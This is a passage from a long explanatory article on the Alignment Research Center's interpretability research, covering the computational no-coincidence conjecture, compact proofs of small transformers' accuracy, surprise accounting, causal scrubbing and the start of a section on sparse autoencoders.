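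The second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, because a circuit could output all zeros so rarely that nobody would find a case by trying inputs. But deep random circuits still didn't behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits.

According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a version of the problem about counting triangles came before the versions about circuits. It has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined by a line with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, this probability is 1% and the expected number of triangles is about a million. ARC defined an outrageous coincidence as somewhat more than n^1.75 triangles (here, 10 million). The verifier had to run in time proportional to the number of lines, because with polynomial time it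 could simply count the triangles.

This version turned out to be true. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to *permanents*, which resemble determinants but are much harder to compute. ARC didn't find this very encouraging. It concluded that these settings were too simple to produce an interesting principle and moved on to circuits, which can have much more varied structure.

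In a reversible circuit, the structure can also be well hidden, which is why the verifier gets an explanation string, π. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether many small random changes that each preserve a reversible circuit's function could make its workings impossible to recover. Suppose someone did this to a circuit whose layout made it obvious why it had property P. Without help, a verifier might find nothing to distinguish the result from a random circuit. But π could list the changes in reverse order, and the verifier could undo them one by one.

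### Why 99% and not 100%

To show that a circuit lacks property P, it is enough to give an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros, which anyone can check quickly. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable proof, and *coNP* is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has property P is therefore a coNP question. Nearly all specialists believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some coNP questions have "yes" answers with no short proof.

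Property P is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given any ordinary circuit D with n inputs, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0, leaving everything else alone. An input with z = 0 then produces an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when no x makes D output 1, and deciding that is a standard coNP-hard problem. (The post's footnote says that P holds when such an x does exist, which is evidently a slip.)

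If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP, so its case depends entirely on V being allowed to be wrong on 1% of circuits. Its researchers compare this to a long random string of bits. One can say with 99% confidence that the share of 0s is between 49.9% and 50.1%, even though some strings are all 0s. A verifier that is allowed a few mistakes only has to spot something non-random that could give a circuit property P, rather than prove that the circuit has it. For example, it could immediately accept any circuit whose mix of gates was far from the usual one.

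Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible pattern. Only the middle n bits now matter, so there are 2^n cases instead of 2^(2n), and the chance that none of them produces n zeros at the end is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n), or about 1/e (37%). The estimate for a random circuit with n = 20 was 10^(−455,000). V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have the property. There may be nothing else to distinguish them from the remaining 63%, so V will probably accept those too. The explanation "the first n bits don't change" makes property P unsurprising, but doesn't show that the circuit has it.

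The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. When a commenter asked about it, an ARC researcher called it a kind of lazy way to avoid claiming too much while still getting a "spicy" conjecture, one that many theoretical computer scientists think is false. He suspected that V could be right for all but an exponentially small share of circuits.

Another commenter asked whether the 99% referred to all random circuits or only to those without property P. Jacob Hilton of ARC answered that the two readings are equivalent if the share of circuits with P shrinks to zero as n grows. He thought this very likely, and said that otherwise ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture, since P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

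### Whether some things are true for no reason

The most persistent critic in the comments on ARC's post thought that Gowers's general principle was almost certainly false. The critic pointed out that some patterns in mathematics hold for every number up to an enormous one and then fail, and that Gödel showed that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The critic also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, which is that often the only way to find out what a simple system will do is to run it. On this view, most true statements can be checked but have no further explanation.

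ARC replied that it isn't asking for proofs. The verifier only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones, and it can use π for this without treating π as a proof. The critic still objected that any formal system for heuristic arguments will have its own limits, so some true statements will look like coincidences within that system.

Hilton answered by counting the possibilities that the coincidence was picked from. If it takes 10 bits to specify one member of a family of possibilities, the family has 2^10 = 1,024 members. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and we shouldn't expect each of them to have a reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect chance to produce one anywhere in the family. An arbitrary program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps isn't a counterexample, because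 there are so many programs that some are bound to stop then.

This answers the critic's examples better than it answers his general argument. Most of the "arbitrary" truths he had in mind aren't improbable in Hilton's sense, whereas property P is when n is large. But the count shows only that luck is a bad explanation for a circuit with the property, not that the real explanation is short, as the conjecture requires. To refute the conjecture along the critic's lines, someone would have to show that for every possible verifier there is a circuit that has property P for reasons too long to write down, and nobody has done this.

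One commenter thought that a definite counterexample was impossible. It would have to be an infinite family of circuits with a proof that each has property P, but a verifier could accept that proof as π and would then work for the whole family. An ARC researcher found this interesting, but pointed out that someone might still prove that every verifier fails on some circuit without being able to say which one.

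A commenter asked why anyone should expect an explanation for a circuit picked at random from all the circuits of depth n that have property P. ARC replied that its researchers had sampled small circuits this way, and that the reason each one had P was immediately obvious from looking at it. The reply doesn't give the circuits' sizes. By the calculation above, small circuits could have P by luck, without any structure, so this result suggests that structured examples are far more common at those sizes. As ARC acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether large circuits have explanations.

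A more technical objection was that the conjecture is trivially true for some choices of gates. The standard example of a reversible gate is the *Toffoli gate*, which flips its third bit when the first two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates always turns an input of all zeros into an output of all zeros, so it never has property P, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions. ARC's example avoids this problem because only one in eight of its 40,320 gates leaves three zeros unchanged. The gates that Gay and colleagues use also avoid it, because they flip one bit according to any function of two others, including functions that equal 1 when both are 0.

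### Attempts to strengthen or refute it

Refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP. If the two were equal, every circuit with property P would have a short proof that it has the property, and a verifier that checked such proofs would satisfy the conjecture. NP ≠ coNP in turn implies that P ≠ NP (here "P" is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time), so a refutation would settle a famous open problem in computer science. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nothing rules out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

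In March 2025, the forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argued that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which 99% is replaced by a figure as close to 100% as one likes. Both percentages count only circuits without property P.

Suppose V satisfies the conjecture, and so wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without property P. Any such mistake can be proved with two short pieces of evidence, an input that shows the circuit lacks P and the π that made V accept it. Whether V wrongly accepts a circuit C is therefore an NP question. Since deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any NP question, a fast algorithm can translate C into another circuit, f(C), which lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

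The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with a suitable π. If C has property P, accepting C is correct, so f(C) also has P and V can accept both. If V wrongly accepts C, f(C) lacks P, and V may still reject f(C).

The second chance doesn't help if V always makes the same mistake on the translated circuit. The author therefore assumes that V rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of the translations, and that a suitable translation also exists for every later round. If δ were one half, seven rounds would reduce the rate of mistakes from 1% to less than 0.01%. The author finds the assumption reasonable but not certain, since the translated circuits might all share some structure that causes the mistake. Hilton saw no particular reason to believe the assumption.

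They also disagreed about what the result means. The author thought that a stronger consequence should make people somewhat less confident in the conjecture, and was inclined to think it false. Under the post's assumptions, however, the length of π and the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks. Hilton found the strengthened version plausible with that much growth allowed, and said that even a proof of the implication without the extra assumption wouldn't much reduce his confidence. But if the length and running time grew slowly enough, the permitted share could be set below a single circuit, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. The verifier would then never be wrong, which would require NP = coNP.

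When the conjecture came out, the Alignment Research Center hadn't worked on it directly for a while, though it described its belief in the conjecture as partly "load-bearing" for its whole agenda. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation since then.

### From circuits to trained networks

Trained networks aren't random draws, so their low loss may not be a coincidence of the relevant kind. Gradient descent searches an enormous space of weights for a low loss, and a long enough search will find improbable results. Hilton's way of counting gives a rough test of whether search alone could account for the low loss.

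A hypothetical language model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so training can't apply more than 16 billion bits of selection. Suppose the model reaches a loss of 3 nats per token on 100 billion training tokens, compared with 10.8 if it gave every token equal probability. That is an improvement of 7.8 nats (about 11 bits) per token, or over 1.1 trillion bits in total. A model's probabilities for all possible texts must add up to 1, so it can give this much extra probability to at most one text in 2^(1.1 trillion). If the training text were a random string of tokens, almost certainly no setting of the weights would predict it this well. Selection can account for at most 16 billion bits of the improvement, and luck can't plausibly account for the more than a trillion that remain.

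With only a billion training tokens, the improvement would be about 11 billion bits, less than the 16 billion available. The test then does not rule out weights that happen to fit the text. The same is true of a network big enough to memorise its data.

So when there is far more data than weights, a low training loss seems outrageous in the sense that ARC requires, and part of the reason must lie in the text, which is far from random. But the conjecture doesn't cover this case. Property P concerns every one of 2^(2n) inputs, so a single exception makes it false, whereas training loss is an average that a few terrible predictions hardly affect. An average is also easy to measure by running the network on a sample, which was one of the problems that made ARC's first formulation fail.

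One commenter told ARC that it should show that the abstract conjecture implies the result it wants, and sketched a version for *transformers*, the type of network used in most language models. In this version, the property is that a transformer T has a low average loss when it predicts text from a random program whose output is much more regular than uniformly random tokens. The commenter conjectured that there is a polynomial-time verifier, using no randomness, that accepts every such T when given some π of polynomial length. For 99% of transformers, the conjecture says, no π would make the verifier accept.

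The commenter argued that V couldn't just test T on a few inputs, because a network with a low average loss might do badly on those. This is right if the inputs are fixed in advance, but π can list a few passages that T predicts well, and any transformer with a low average loss has some. A newly initialised transformer gives every token a similar probability, so it probably predicts no passage well. A verifier that ran T on the listed passages and checked the loss would seem to meet both conditions, even though π would contain nothing about how T works. The transformer version is closer to what ARC cares about, but in this form it is probably true for an uninteresting reason. A better version would have to exclude explanations that are just measurements, and ARC had already found that distinction hard to define in 2022.

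### What would remain open if the conjecture were true

Even for circuits, the conjecture guarantees less than its motivation suggests. The Alignment Research Center concedes that some verifier might satisfy the conjecture with strings that don't describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense. The center thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

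A polynomial limit on the length of π also allows explanations that would be useless in practice. If the length grew with the square of the network's size, an explanation for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, could contain about 3 × 10^22 numbers. ARC believes that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but this is a stronger claim than the conjecture. Even if a short explanation exists, there might be no feasible way to find it.

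It is also unclear how much an explanation of low training loss would help ARC understand the dangers it worries about. A commenter asked whether "the network has learned a compressed lookup table of its training data" would count as an explanation. An ARC researcher answered that their best guess at an explanation was a model of how the network's activations are distributed. This model would include facts such as "Barack" usually being followed by "Obama", and would get them from the data, as the network does.

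The commenter thought this missed the hard part, because predicting text well takes a vast amount of knowledge but, for most tokens, not much intelligence. Most of an explanation of low loss would therefore be about stored knowledge, and whatever makes a capable model dangerous might account for very little of the loss. ARC's researcher said that their picture wasn't fully worked out and that they would have to answer "I don't know" to some follow-up questions.

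## 2024: Proofs of accuracy and a score for explanations

Even if every trained network has an explanation, researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. One possible test is how short a proof of the network's accuracy each explanation allows. Someone who understands how a network gets its answers should be able to prove that most of them are right without checking each one, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with funding from ARC.

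### The largest of four numbers

Each of these networks receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, with one *attention head* and no MLP. An attention head gives each input number a share of attention, then adds up the numbers' contributions to the output in those proportions. The team trained 151 networks from different random weights. On average, they got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

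All 151 models work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. For an input of 20, 50, 31 and 8, practically all the attention goes to 50. Near-ties are harder, since a 50 alongside three 49s gets only about 53% of the attention.

A proof in this work consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a percentage, a mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy, and a record of running the program on one network. The record is by far the longest part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

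The longest proof runs the network on every input and gives its exact accuracy. At the other extreme, proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time requires no computation, but the guarantee is *vacuous*. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them between these extremes.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
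| Sets of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, with cheaper error bounds | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The right-hand column roughly measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It gives how many numbers someone would still have to look up to predict the network's outputs completely, if the structure the proof assumes is right. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

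The proof that checks sets of three numbers uses the fact that attention mixes contributions. Take the input 17, 52, 8, 30. The largest number is 52, and the last number, 30, matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right on every input that contains only 52, 30 and 17, and on every input that contains only 52, 30 and 8 (always with 30 last), it must also be right on the original input. There are only about 262,000 sets of three numbers, and the proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. The accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points below the network's actual accuracy.

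Checking only pairs requires more knowledge of the network. Because small numbers get so little attention, the proof can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for each of them. This takes less computation, but the worst cases of different parts of the network may not be possible at the same time. For example, suppose one part contributes y to the correct answer's score and another contributes −y, where y is a number from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that finds each part's minimum separately gets 0 for the first part (when y is 0) and −10 for the second (when y is 10), which add up to −10.

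The team reduced this problem by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. This raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%. Further simplifications lost most of that guarantee and hardly shortened the proof, because the team had found no shortcut for the part of the network that copies numbers to the output.

Proofs of equal length also tended to guarantee more for networks that matched the explanation more closely, although the relationship was loose. The results support the idea that a better explanation gives a better proof, at least for one simple task.

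### Small errors that a proof has to add up

An explanation never describes trained weights exactly. In these networks, nearly all of the attention pattern comes from a single rule, that bigger numbers get more attention. This rule is about 620 times stronger than the next-largest pattern. The rest looks like noise and has almost no effect, but a proof still has to show that it couldn't have changed the answers. Without knowing anything about the noise, the only way to show this is to assume it affects the answers as badly as it possibly could.

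These worst cases accumulate. Suppose a network's output includes 10,000 independent errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 1 in magnitude. But unless a proof can rule out all the errors having the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to simplify the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices. They could replace each matrix with a simple approximation that had a small error. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee vacuous. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors are harmless, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors like these don't build up.

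This gets worse in networks with more layers. If each layer can at most double the error from the layer before, an error of 0.01 at the start could grow to about 10 after ten layers, though in practice it might shrink.

### Proofs for modular addition and permutations

Two follow-ups in 2024 applied the method to networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, as a clock face represents hours, and add the angles. But they had checked what the MLP does only by running it on every input.

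Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a number c that might be the answer to a + b, and a frequency k (how far the angle turns when a number goes up by one), the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, so c gets the highest score when it is the correct answer. Each neuron in the MLP contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, and with enough rectangles the sum is close to the integral.

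For the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. A proof that took time proportional to the number of neurons, without running the network on every pair of inputs, could guarantee only upper limits of 48% to 70% on this difference. Any limit below 100% is informative, but these are far above the actual differences. They attribute the gap partly to errors in neighbouring rectangles that cancel each other out, an effect they don't know how to calculate quickly. They also trained 151 networks and found that every neuron's input and output frequencies matched as expected in 100 of them. In most of those 100, the sum was again close to the integral.

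*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare competing explanations. In its main task, a network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Two earlier research teams had given conflicting explanations of how networks do this.

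Wu and colleagues wrote a program that receives a network's weights and an explanation π and returns a guaranteed accuracy. It works in four steps:

1. It uses π to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one. Under their new explanation, the task's symmetry makes this margin the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
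3. It bounds how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. With the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input. With one of the earlier explanations, it couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100. That explanation had passed experiments in which researchers altered parts of a network and observed the effect. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation couldn't be right, the results still seemed to support it.

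The new explanation also gave vacuous guarantees for about half the networks. Many of these turned out to work differently from the explanation. For the 55 networks without such deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A failed proof can therefore reveal a gap in the explanation, but Wu and colleagues caution that it isn't strong evidence that the explanation is wrong. The proof may have used too pessimistic a bound for a part that the explanation described correctly.

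### Later work on compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by other researchers, describes compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. But someone still had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task, which was impractical for large models.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this step in principle. A *crosscoder* is an additional network trained to describe the activations in many layers of a model as combinations of *features*, patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

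The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time. If the description of layer l − 1 is off by at most ε, and layer l can multiply an error by at most K, then the description of layer l is off by at most Kε plus any new error from that layer. In an MLP layer, much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The proof keeps only the largest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error.

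In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the largest feature at a neuron made up only 30% of the total on average. Penalising overlap during the crosscoder's training raised this to about 80%, but made its description of the activations about 20% less accurate. This gave an informative bound within a single MLP layer. The bounds for the whole model remained vacuous, and the method isn't yet practical for large models.

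*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification programs to find parts of image-recognition networks that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. These guarantees don't cover average performance on a task.

### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

The Alignment Research Center found the link between understanding and proof length encouraging, but concluded that proofs about large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal. Proving that a network's leftover errors don't combine systematically means proving a lack of structure, which is extremely hard even in pure mathematics. For example, the Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you always reach 1. If the results are even or odd more or less at random, the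 numbers should tend to shrink, but nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1.

ARC's alternative was to estimate the typical effect of the leftover errors, rather than the worst one, by applying its presumption of independence. Unlike a guarantee, such an estimate can err in either direction. Gross and colleagues had also suggested moving from worst-case proofs to heuristic estimates of this kind.

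In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on a version of the maximum-finding network that takes ten different numbers. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to run them all. He estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, which is closer to a loss than accuracy is.

His method follows the network's calculation step by step and describes each quantity by ten numbers: the average of the lowest tenth of its values, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten. With one group instead of ten, this would be the mean propagation that ARC described in 2022.

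For the trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true figure was 0.99990. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the 95.3% guarantee, which was for networks with four inputs and used a different measure of success. But Wu's calculation and the one behind the guarantee scale similarly, since the work in both grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

An estimator could get close to the accuracy of a nearly perfect network just by assuming near-perfection, so Wu also made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to the weights. His estimates of their accuracy were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a valid proof can never overstate accuracy. The coarse grouping may be part of the cause, because using more than ten groups consistently lowered the estimates.

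### Counting surprise in bits

A heuristic estimate has no proof length or guaranteed bound by which to judge the explanation behind it. ARC also still needed a penalty for long explanations. In June 2024, the Alignment Research Center proposed *surprise accounting*, which puts both considerations into a single score:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

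The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The surprise of the explanation counts everything that had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. These two terms correspond to a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits.

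ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half is another tree of the same shape with the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.

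The simplest improvement is to notice that the last gate is an OR. This adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now adds only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. Further along, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the pair into the final gate, so stating this pattern takes 15 bits.

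The pattern makes the two halves more likely to disagree. The two inputs in a pair are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. The correlation shrinks by half at each of the next three layers, because two corresponding gates preserve it if one is an AND and the other an OR, and eliminate it if they are the same. The final gate then receives two values with a correlation of −0.125, which raises its chance of outputting TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

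The third pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half then always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. This leaves no surprise in the outputs, and the total is 16 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to state and saved 15.08, so on its own it was barely worth including. It became valuable only together with the pattern of AND and OR gates. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations by gradient descent, because a search that improves an explanation in small steps may get little reward for finding half of a mechanism.

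### When an explanation is complete

The Alignment Research Center judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Its researcher built the example circuit by choosing the top half at random and then making the bottom half its opposite. A circuit of this shape with random gates has a 1 in 2²³ chance of fitting the pattern, so the design involved 23 bits of optimisation. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

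The same accounting applies to a trained model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 examples as "yes" or "no" and gets every label right. This result carries 1,000 bits of surprise if we expected the model to guess at random. Now suppose an explanation takes 200 bits to state and predicts that the model will be right 99% of the time. The remaining surprise is 1,000 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 14.5 bits, so the total is about 215 bits.

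Adding detail to an explanation is worthwhile only if it removes more bits of surprise than it takes to state. An explanation that predicted 99.9% accuracy would leave 1.4 bits of surprise, so the extra detail would have to take fewer than 13 bits. Listing all 1,000 right answers would leave no surprise but take 1,000 bits, which is no better than having no explanation. ARC would still accept such a list as a full explanation if nothing had a lower total, as might happen with a model that had memorised its data.

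Whether 215 bits is low enough depends on how much freedom training had to fit the labels. Gabriel Wu puts the limit at the logarithm of the size of the space that training searched, which he takes to be roughly the number of parameters (for these networks, the weights). If we count one bit per parameter, the answer for three sizes of model would be as follows:

- With 50 parameters, training could have supplied at most 50 bits of luck. The remaining 165 bits are still a coincidence, and there should be a better explanation.
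- With 215 parameters, the explanation is within the limit, and nothing in the accounting suggests that a better one exists.
- With 2,000 parameters, even the 1,000 bits without any explanation are within the limit. Training might have fitted each label separately, so the model's accuracy alone gives no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

For the same reason, an explanation of a large language model can be enormous and still count as complete. For the hypothetical model with a billion 16-bit weights, whose low loss amounted to more than a trillion bits, a complete explanation could have a total of up to 16 billion bits.

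The parameter count is only an upper limit on how much training had to determine. Wu notes that if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights, the limit should be lower. Two models with the same number of parameters could then need explanations of very different quality.

ARC hoped to use the score to find explanations as well as to judge them. It would set up a general form of explanation with adjustable numbers and use gradient descent to minimise the total surprise, probably while the model itself was training. For a large model, researchers would have to measure the surprise on a sample of inputs, but a good explanation could still reveal something about the rest. If we knew only that the example circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and it would show that the circuit outputs TRUE on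 every input.

### What the score leaves undefined

The number of bits depends on what else the network could have been. ARC counted 1 bit for the final OR gate because it assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely types of gate, it would have counted 2 bits. One could also count the bits needed to pick out that gate from the circuit's fifteen, which would add almost 4. These choices hardly matter when the alternative is 256 bits, but they could determine whether an explanation falls just above or below the limit.

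The natural comparison for a trained network is less clear. It might be random weights, weights with the same overall spread as the trained ones, or networks that share some of its mechanisms. ARC wanted to allow explanations that combine several such comparisons, but had no rule for doing so. It acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to a formal definition.

The penalty for an explanation's own complexity is also hard to calculate. If an explanation has already accounted for one part of a network, checking a consequence of that part shouldn't add to the penalty, so someone has to decide which steps are independent coincidences. For a language model, they must also decide how to penalize facts about the text, such as which words are common. The circuit example doesn't help with this because it has no training data.

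The amount of optimisation is just as uncertain. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the small language model Pythia 31M is nearly 40 bits per weight, rather than one. That figure is too high for matching the loss alone, but the limit could still change a lot depending on how one measures the optimisation.

Wu didn't do the accounting for his own estimate. The network he studied has about 8,500 parameters, and he strongly suspected that his argument's total surprise was over the limit. An almost exact estimate can therefore still fall short of a full explanation by ARC's standard. He also had no way to apply his method to a single input, which anomaly detection would require.

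ARC has kept surprise accounting but rarely uses it for measurement. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained networks for researchers to explain, still named it as the test of full understanding. ARC said that in practice it judges a mechanistic estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

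## 2022 to 2026: How much of the loss human-readable explanations recover

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can read. They usually test an explanation by replacing part of the network with a stand-in built from it, running the altered network on real data, and measuring the loss again. If the explanation leaves out something important, the loss should go up. They rarely use proofs or estimators of the kind ARC has in mind.

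### Loss recovered

A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often convert it into a fraction:

fraction recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss).

To *ablate* part of a network is to disable it, for example by setting all its activations to zero. A replacement that works as well as the original part scores 100%, and one that works no better than ablation scores 0%.

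Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 nats. Its loss rises to 10 when researchers ablate one layer's activations, and to 3.3 when they replace them with the stand-in. The fraction of the loss recovered is (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.0) = 6.7/7, or 96%.

Despite the 96% score, a gap of 0.3 nats is large for a language model, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from its training compute C with the curve L(C) = aC^b + c. If c is 2 nats and b is −0.1, reducing the loss from 3.3 to 3.0 takes about 14 times as much compute. Under these assumptions, the altered model predicts text about as well as one trained with 7% of the original's compute, so the missing 4% of the score may include much of what the rest of the training achieved.

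The score also depends on how researchers ablate the activations. Setting them to zero can put them far outside their normal range and disrupt every later layer. If replacing them with their averages gave an ablated loss of 5 instead of 10, the same stand-in would score only 85%.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposed a more systematic test. The approach drew partly on ARC's work on heuristic arguments. A hypothesis in this method lists the parts of a network that matter and what each depends on. The test then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

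For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. When the network runs on 5, 6, 7, the test can replace A's activation with the one from a run on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both. It can take B's activation from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input at all. The test works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements together. Each part's activations stay in their usual range because the replacements come from real inputs.

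Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 0% corresponded to the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. One hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Adding a detailed account of how two of them work gave a score of 88%, and adding an account of the third instead gave 84%. With both accounts, the score fell to 72%.

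The other test concerned *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, they predict "B". The standard account of how they work recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where such predictions are often useful. Redwood's revised account, in which the heads compare three tokens at a time and use information from several additional routes, recovered 86%.

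A poor explanation can still score well. The hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. A hypothesis can also score higher because it misses a connection between the network's errors. Suppose a network makes two errors that are always both +1 or both −1. Their sum is 2 or −2, so its average square is 4. If the hypothesis misses this connection, the test draws the two errors from different inputs. They then cancel half the time, and the average square falls to 2. The scrubbed network may therefore do better than the real one. Redwood concluded that further arguments can always overturn such an explanation. ARC holds the same view of heuristic arguments in general.

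One of the method's authors later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They had seen scores of around 20% and 50% for the explanations of these two networks, and couldn't tell whether such explanations were mostly right or basically wrong. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the work, wrote in a review of it that its main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. A commenter replied that the method had worked decently on toy models, including networks that do modular addition.

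### Sparse autoencoders in GPT-4

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows that even a score above 95% can leave a lot out. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a much longer list of features, z, of which only a few are active, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

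z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

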